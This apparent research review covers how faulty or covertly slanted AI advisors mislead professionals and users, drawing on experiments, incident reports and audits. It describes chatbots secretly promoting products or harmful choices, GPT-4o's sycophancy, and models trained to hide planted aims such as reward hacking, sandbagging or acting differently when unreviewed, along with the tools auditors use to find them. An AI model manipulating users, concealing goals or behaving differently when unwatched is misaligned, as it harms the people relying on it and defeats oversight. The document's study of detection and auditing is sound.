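Earlier evidence comes from two medical experiments from 2023, which used older or simulated systems rather than today's language models. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) summarizes the larger one. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians in 13 American states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with breathing failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On two cases without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, of which three were sound and three were systematically biased. Half the clinicians also saw images meant to explain the predictions.

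| Change in accuracy from 73.0% (percentage points) | Sound predictions | Biased predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| With explanations | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did almost four times as much harm as the sound ones did good. If these effects carried over to a hospital, clinicians would be no better off with the model once about one prediction in five was biased, because the gain from the sound predictions (0.8 × 2.9) would roughly equal the loss from the biased ones (0.2 × 11.3).

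The explanations reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, with an uncertainty range from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. They may have helped a little, but not enough to make the biased model safe. One likely reason is that an image can show which part of an X-ray influenced a prediction but not whether the model interpreted it correctly. Pneumonia and heart failure can both show up in the lungs, so highlighting the lungs doesn't help a clinician tell them apart. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that such explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, and that different methods can contradict each other.

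The other experiment tested whether experience protects people from wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

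| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how much of the gap came from wrong suggestions misleading readers, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and correct ones probably helped. Sánchez points out that the simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

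A system can also mislead people by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, they typically found 71% of the cancers on their own but only 39% with the AI. The study was small and had an unusually high share of such cases. Similarly, if an AI advisor fails to mention a risk or an option, its users may overlook it too.

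### Physicians with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three cases with altered suggestions, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each of those.

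NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, although nobody required them to. Their training evidently did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a Chinese hospital in which 28 physicians each diagnosed five real cases. They first diagnosed each case on their own, then saw a list of ten possible diagnoses from one of OpenAI's models, and finally read the model's reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved so much that their scores no longer differed significantly from those of the specialists. When the list did not include the right disease, physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning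 did not help.

The lists that Yu and colleagues call biased contained the model's ordinary errors, not planted ones. A physician may also fail to improve with a useless list without being misled by it. The study was so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The physicians rated the faulty lists as less useful, but only after learning the correct diagnosis, so the ratings are not evidence that they had noticed anything wrong beforehand.

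The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and varied the form of GPT-4's advice. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A single diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

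Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. Their figures for wrong advice don't fully support this. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only its answer. The advantage of the reasoning remained after adjusting for how often the model was right, so it may have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct advice. Radiologists who saw the list of alternatives followed wrong advice more often, adopting the first entry 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong.

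*Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that text explanations barely improved people's ability to judge when to rely on an AI system, but that showing the system's confidence in each answer improved it significantly. Showing confidence helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, which a model with a systematic error may not be.

### Advisors with a hidden aim

The medical experiments tested wrong advice from systems that had no incentive to mislead. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave some of its 233 participants an AI advisor with a hidden aim. Participants read about a hypothetical purchase or a personal conflict and rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after discussing them with an AI system. In the personal scenarios, 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option when the system was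 secretly promoting one, compared with 13% when it was neutral. For the financial scenarios, the paper's results section gives 61% and 28%, while its summary gives 62% and 36%.

Most people who talked to a manipulative system found it helpful, including 87% in the financial scenarios. Only 13% of that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so.

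The largest of these experiments used real products and had 2,012 participants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly labelled one book in five as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used ordinary search, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

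| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to favour sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to favour them without making it obvious | 40.7% | 9.5% |

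For each participant, the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored gives a score, and the last column shows the average. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When the chatbot openly favoured sponsored books, 22% of participants reported bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting.

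Labels and a warning lowered the share of people who chose sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not consider them when judging the chatbot's recommendations. This is plausible, because a label identifies the promoted product but not the slanted statements. In the conversations that ended with a sponsored book, the chatbot tended to add more reservations about the other books or describe them more briefly. Shoppers could have noticed this only by comparing how the chatbot treated each book.

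Participants' satisfaction with their choices would not have revealed the slant either. When the researchers offered $1 in exchange for the chosen book, about a third of participants kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Even after the researchers explained the experiment, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. However, people might be more careful with a large purchase than with an e-book.

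Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied the effect of biased AI recommendations on hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI*. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people picked candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that with racially biased recommendations, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Because the candidates were equally qualified, a manager who reviewed any single hire would have found nothing to correct.

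Reviewing many decisions together can reveal a bias that is invisible in any one of them. People who picked books at random would choose a sponsored one 20% of the time. If a company reviewed 50 conversations and investigated whenever at least 16 ended with a sponsored book, an unbiased chatbot would trigger an investigation about 3% of the time. A chatbot that raised the rate to 40.7%, as in the last row of the table, would trigger one about 92% of the time. The company would need to know which books to count, but with a misaligned advisor, perhaps nobody would know in advance which answers its aim affects.

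### How equal accuracy can hide a change in errors

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain to decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some got recommendations from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Organizations often judge an advisor by how often its users are right, which can miss this kind of bias.

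Benk and Miller measured this with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people distinguish two kinds of cases from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of true cases that a person accepts, F is the share of false cases that the person accepts, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, then:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

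Suppose an auditor examines 200 payments, half of them fraudulent:

| | Without an advisor | With an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught (of 100) | 65 | 75 |
| Honest payments flagged (of 100) | 25 | 35 |
| Total errors | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Threshold | 0.14 | −0.14 |

With the advisor, the auditor is no better at recognizing fraud and makes the same number of errors, but misses fewer frauds and accuses more honest people. The threshold falls by 0.29, within the range of 0.19 to 0.34 that Benk and Miller found for people who got recommendations. The largest drop was among people who also got explanations and signs of the system's uncertainty. Participants who knew more about the task were better at recognizing themes, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. The participants were not professionals and each judged only 20 puzzles,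 so the size of the shift could be quite different in real work.

Average accuracy is an even weaker check on an advisor that slants only certain answers. Suppose an advisor gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them about one supplier, and 90% are right. If its errors fall at random, about five of the 50 are wrong. But another advisor with the same accuracy could get 40 of the 50 wrong in the supplier's favour and only 60 of the other 950 wrong. An organization would have to count errors by kind, and by who gained from them, to tell the two advisors apart.

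### Distrust and feedback

Other research has found that people trust machines too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon a tool after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and to judge it more harshly than a human advisor. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies found that people distrust or override algorithmic advice, most strongly among highly trained experts. Physicians may also fail to use good advice. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

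Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much people react to errors they have seen. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the same success rate as in the demonstration, using the tool would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Doubts about their own instructions to the tool may explain why bids were low overall. But bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20, so participants reacted to errors in the right direction but too weakly.

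Telling people the correct answers seems to help most. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants who got this feedback adjusted their reliance on the AI system to match its reliability. Participants who were confident in their own answer and had learned that the system was consistently unhelpful followed it only 21% of the time, which was not significantly more than chance. Without feedback, the system changed people's minds 89% of the time when they had low confidence in their first answer and 44% when they had high confidence.

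Many organizations cannot give this kind of feedback because they learn the outcomes years later or never. A lender, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Feedback could even be harmful if only a few of an advisor's answers are slanted, because users would learn from hundreds of good answers to rely on it and would be less likely to question the slanted ones.

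Another common proposal is to ask people to decide before they see the advice. Participants in the studies by Yu and Sabour and their colleagues did this, and faulty advice still affected many of them. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat. It at least gives an organization a record of people's initial decisions, which it can use to measure how far and in which direction the advice moves them.

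In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. How hard the advice is to check may matter more than its source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify independently. This would explain both kinds of failure, since people who can't tell good advice from bad will accept some errors and reject some correct answers.

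### From one session to months of use

Nearly all these experiments lasted a single session. Faulty advice may do less harm in real work, because professionals have more at stake, can consult colleagues and often know things about a case that the system does not. Real systems can also bring large benefits. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

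Other differences could make the harm greater. An advisor in daily use may be wrong once in a hundred answers instead of three times in six, so its users have fewer chances to notice a pattern. Long use may also weaken the skills people need to check its answers. Even within one session, Benk and Miller found that people who got recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their threshold further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while those who worked alone did not. But people don't seem to need months to develop trust. In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants' reliance on the AI system was already 83% on the first question.

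The best evidence from long-term use is older and comes from a technical glitch. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied American call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The glitch caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The workers followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, probably because they had other information about the family. Since the glitch was not a planned experiment, other differences between the cases may explain part of this. The workers overrode many of the wrong scores one at a time but did not discover the glitch. According to the study, they might have discovered it if the tool had shown them more information.

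## Incident reports on AI advisors in use

Unlike those call workers, users of AI chatbots exposed several faults in 2025 and 2026, partly because so many people use the same system that complaints accumulate quickly. The developers have published accounts of some of these faults. Evidence about institutions that relied on AI output for a report or decision comes from released letters, a parliamentary inquiry and audits.

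### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

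The fault came from training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score each answer on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

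Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total score, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69. The two answers tie when the share reaches 40%. Two changes that each add 7 percentage points to the share would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

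Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally showed good results. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. It weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

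The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model trained partly to win users' approval should do well on a test of users' approval, whether or not its advice is good. The expert testers were more useful because they could object to something that no test covered.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and block releases over it, even if the A/B results are good.

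The correction was fast, but the fault was also easy to notice because the change was abrupt, and regular users could compare the new answers with those of the week before. If a model became a little more flattering with each of ten updates, users would have no such contrast.

### Bugs in Anthropic's servers and products

In August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company could not easily distinguish the first complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating when the complaints became more frequent and persistent in late August, and found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

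Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, gives dates for two faults in Claude. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact in the last week. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and two other models from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that running Claude on three kinds of hardware made such faults harder to manage.

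Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's report, which Willison quotes in the blog post *Anthropic*. The small share of affected requests would also have made the bugs hard to detect. Suppose a bug affects 1% of requests and the model recovers in half of them. On a test of 1,000 questions, the model would lose at most five correct answers because of the bug. If it normally gets 80% right, its score will vary by about 13 answers from one set of questions to another by chance.

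Anthropic said that detailed reports from users also helped it identify and isolate the bugs. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. An organization that uses an AI advisor for confidential work should probably keep its own examples of doubtful answers, since the developer may never see them.

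A similar episode followed in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming tool, described very different symptoms depending on when and how they used it. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three unrelated changes it had made in March and April that affected different users at different times. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), lists them as a change to default settings, a caching bug and one line in the system prompt that lowered evaluation scores by 3%. Programmers who used the model directly, without Claude Code or related products, were unaffected. Someone who tested only the model would therefore have found nothing wrong, so an organization needs to test the whole product its staff use.

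These bugs made answers worse without slanting them in any particular direction. They also affected a lot of programming work, where a bad answer often shows up as code that doesn't run, a signal that bad advice about a merger or a hire doesn't give.

### Deloitte's review of a welfare system

Australia's employment department, DEWR, hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent works by his colleagues, and Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* first reported the errors, according to Accounting Times.

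The department learned of the report's errors on 22 August, seven weeks after delivery, when a journalist asked about them. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. It also made errors in summarizing the Amato case, in which the government had conceded that Robodebt's averaging could not establish a debt. CFO Dive cites an Associated Press report that one quotation from a federal court judgment was fabricated.

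DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte disclosed that it had also used AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. Six days later, DEWR complained that nobody at Deloitte had told it AI had caused the errors, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587. Deloitte's chief executive apologized by letter in October (Deloitte, 2025) and accepted that staff had not followed the firm's review procedures.

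Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect any finding or recommendation. This may be true, since a recommendation can be sound even if its footnote is wrong. But Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the check behind this claim, and the check seems to have been incomplete. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that in February 2026 a further corrected version replaced Deloitte's September revision.

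### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety group run by Birmingham City Council decided to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain in November 2023, against West Ham United. That match never took place, and the police had got the claim from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

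The invented match got most of the attention, but it entered the police's case after the group had first decided on the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, found that Copilot had caused a more serious problem by also supplying some of the key claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played in November 2024. Some of these claims were in a police letter sent six days before the decision. The committee concluded that the police's view of events in Amsterdam was the main reason for recommending the ban.

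Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, compared the police's written claims with Dutch evidence. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists eight inaccurate statements, including these:

| Claim by West Midlands Police | Dutch evidence |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200 |
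| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Other people threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All four errors made the disorder or the fans' part in it look worse, so they were systematic. It is unclear how much of this bias came from Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption", so people were responsible for at least some of the errors. Cooke attributes the one-sidedness to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. An AI system can make this bias worse by quickly supplying more of the material the user expects.

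Some of the report's material never went through the force's intelligence unit, whose job was to validate it, although senior officers did approve the report. The safety group had asked for a clearer justification of the ban but did not seriously challenge the one it got.

On 23 November the *Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognize parts of the account. The next day Nick Timothy MP (2025) published the police's report, so anyone could check it. *The JC* reported that on 1 December Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the committee that the West Ham match had never happened.

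It took another six weeks to establish that AI was involved. Guildford told the committee in December that the error came from a social media search, and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Someone else in the force then told Cooke's inspectors that it was "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence on 12 January. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because staff had used Copilot without authorization and had not told him. In March officers still could not use Copilot, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). By August the police watchdog was investigating the conduct of five people, including Guildford, who had left the force (IOPC, 2026).

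### The American tax service's chatbot

In December 2021, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) introduced a chatbot for tax debts. It is simpler than the other systems, giving preprogrammed answers without generative AI. Auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tested it in March 2025, more than three years after its launch. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (TIGTA, 2026) reports that it failed on 44 of 53 search terms. It did not recognize "Debit Card", for example, and answered some terms with computer code.

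The IRS had never checked the chatbot's accuracy. Officials had nonetheless credited chatbots with reducing phone calls. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had helped and thanked them for feedback that it said would improve the service. When the auditors requested the answers, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed them, so the IRS may well have missed years of user reports about the faults.

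Records of the related live chats, in which employees answer questions, were also unreliable. They showed one employee handling 603 conversations at once, although the system allowed only three. The IRS agreed with all the auditors' recommendations and said it had fixed the broken links and insufficient answers.

A second audit, in September 2026, looked at how the IRS documents its AI systems. Managers said they had checked the data, but auditors found no record of any testing for four of the five systems they examined (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). If a fault appears in one of those four systems, nobody will be able to look up whether the tests covered it.

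### Why invented citations are easier to catch than slanted judgement

A library catalogue or a list of past matches can settle whether a book or a match exists. The supposed author of a nonexistent book may also notice the error and has a reason to object. West Midlands Police never defended the existence of the West Ham match. But on the day Lord Mann exposed that error, Guildford was still defending the account of Amsterdam and suggested that politicians had pressed the Dutch police to change their story. Cooke's inspectors reviewed about 200 documents and held 20 interviews, including with the Dutch commanders, before he concluded that West Midlands Police had exaggerated.

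Deloitte's report cited a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte used the article to support a principle of software design, but the article argues against imposing excessive conditions on welfare recipients. A reviewer who only confirmed that the article existed might have corrected the title, but finding the larger error required reading the article.

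A slanted recommendation also takes much more evidence to detect than an invented reference. If 12 of a report's 100 references are invented, someone who checks 10 at random has a 74% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to prove a fault. An advisor choosing between two equally good suppliers might recommend one of them 60% of the time instead of half. In 10 decisions it would typically recommend that supplier six times, but an unbiased advisor would do so six or more times in 38% of such samples. A reviewer would need about 160 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

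Invented citations have been a useful sign that nobody checked a document properly. If newer models invent fewer sources, reviewers will see this sign less often, even if the models' judgement is no better.

### Who found the faults

Outsiders or users noticed most of these faults first:

| Case | Time in use before the fault was recognized | Checks it passed | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Automated tests, A/B test | Users and OpenAI's monitoring |
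| Claude bugs, 2025 | About 3 weeks | Automated evaluations | Users |
| Deloitte's report | 7 weeks | Deloitte's review, delivery to the client | An academic and a journalist |
| Police report | About 4 weeks | Approval by senior officers | The press, the Dutch police and a government adviser |
| Tax chatbot | Over 3 years | None | Government auditors |

Internal checks may work more often than incident reports suggest, because a fault that a tester catches before release usually produces no complaint, inquiry or news story. The same problem affects larger collections, such as the AI Incident Database, a public website that gathers reports of harm from AI systems. Its entry on the police case includes The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026), which begins with Guildford's admission to the committee. A researcher who used that article to record who found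 the fault could easily credit Guildford and overlook the person who told the inspectors.

Press coverage can also distort the apparent share of faults found by insiders and outsiders. Suppose insiders find 90 faults and outsiders find 10, and journalists report 2 of the insiders' discoveries and 8 of the outsiders'. In a database built from those news stories, outsiders would account for 80% of discoveries, when they had made 10%. Such a database is therefore poor evidence of how often each detection channel works, though it is good evidence that a kind of failure has happened.

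### Whether any advisor had a hidden aim

As of December 2026, no publicly documented case involves an AI advisor pursuing a hidden aim inside an institution. The GPT-4o update comes closest. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model fits the definition of a misaligned advisor, since its answers won users' approval at the expense of good advice. But it flattered people openly, and there is no sign that it concealed anything. Ordinary errors by the AI tools and careless checking by people are enough to explain the Deloitte and police cases.

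The absence of known cases is some evidence against crude and widespread manipulation, which users would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against an advisor slanting a few recommendations at one company. The company's staff would see only a series of reasonable recommendations, and outsiders would have no obvious error to catch, such as a nonexistent book attributed to a real scholar or a factual claim that a foreign police force could dispute.

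## Tests on AI models with planted faults

No institution has reported an AI advisor with a hidden aim, so nobody can estimate from real cases how often an organization would notice one. Researchers instead plant a hidden aim or habit in a model through training, give the model to auditors who do not know what was planted, and count how often the auditors find it.

### Audits for hidden aims

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model the aim of *reward hacking*, or getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. They then trained the model to conceal this aim and asked four human teams to find it. Three teams did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

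Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. If each team had only a 50% chance of success, three or more would still succeed 31% of the time. The same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. Success may also depend on how much access auditors have to the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar contest in which prompting the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

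Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit any number of times. They built 56 models with 14 planted habits. Some of these habits amount to slanted advice. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They then trained the models not to admit their habits when asked.

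The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. One of the tools was a set of conversations from Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model invents scenarios to test another.

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus conversations recorded by Petri | 30.9% |
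| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many attempts at dictating how the model's answer begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many attempts at having the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many attempts at having the model continue a plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than chat. The agent never used the text-continuation technique in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. Tools for looking inside a model helped with some habits, but none matched the best prompting tools overall.

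Sometimes the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the habit. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned their habits from documents describing them, and in 22% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and were less likely to disclose their habits. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden aim would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a real aim might be harder to find than either kind of planted habit, because training a model on one narrow habit leaves traces that a gradually acquired aim might not. The scoring was also generous, since an organization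 with ten theories about its advisor would still have to find out which, if any, was true.

### Comparing and retraining the model

Auditors do better if they also have the model that the suspected one was made from. In *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave a small model a preference for the soft drink Fanta that showed only when related topics came up. Petri found the preference in 33% of its 30 sessions, and the AuditBench agent found it in 17%.

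The researchers then trained a small add-on that made the original model imitate the suspect model. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mainly reproduced the most consistent difference, the preference for Fanta. The preference now came up in answers on unrelated subjects. Petri found it in every session and the AuditBench agent found it in 67% of sessions. When the planted fault was a fondness for owls, Petri's detection rate rose from 37% to 70% and the agent's from 13% to 30%.

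These results may overstate how well the method works, because the add-on works much like the technique that planted the bias. A company that rents an AI advisor also rarely has the original model to compare it with. The vendor does, so a customer could reasonably ask whether the vendor has made that comparison.

Another approach is to see how easily a model learns a bad habit. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models, with one faulty and one sound model in each. One faulty model, for instance, warned users about obvious dangers except when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The researchers tried ten kinds of prompt meant to bring out the bad habits, with 100 answers to each, and could not tell the faulty models from the sound ones.

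The researchers then trained every model on blatant examples of the habit while letting only 5% of each model's parameters change. In all five pairs, the faulty model picked up the habit more readily than the sound one. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from a clean model, even though the training examples were only related to the planted habits. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6, an open model that sometimes pretends to have run code. When the researchers let only 5% of its trainable parameters change, Qwen3.6 learned to do this blatantly but did not learn to lash out at users.

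An auditor using this method still has to guess roughly what the habit is. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### False alarms and sensitive scores

An auditor that reports a fault in every model will catch all the faulty ones but also wrongly accuse all the sound ones. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined a model with no planted habit and, under two ordinary prompts, correctly concluded that there was nothing to find in only 49% and 53% of attempts. When it was wrong, it mostly accused the model of having vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model.

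False alarms matter more when hidden aims are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 AI advisors have a hidden aim, and an audit flags 67% of those 5 but also half of the other 95. It would raise about 51 alarms, and only about three would be correct.

Repeating an audit until it finds something raises the chance of a false alarm. If one session has a 17% chance of finding a real bias, ten independent sessions have an 84% chance of finding it at least once. But if each session has a 10% chance of reporting a bias in a sound model, ten sessions have a 65% chance of doing so at least once. For this reason, Talaei and colleagues report the share of the 30 sessions that succeeded, rather than whether any did.

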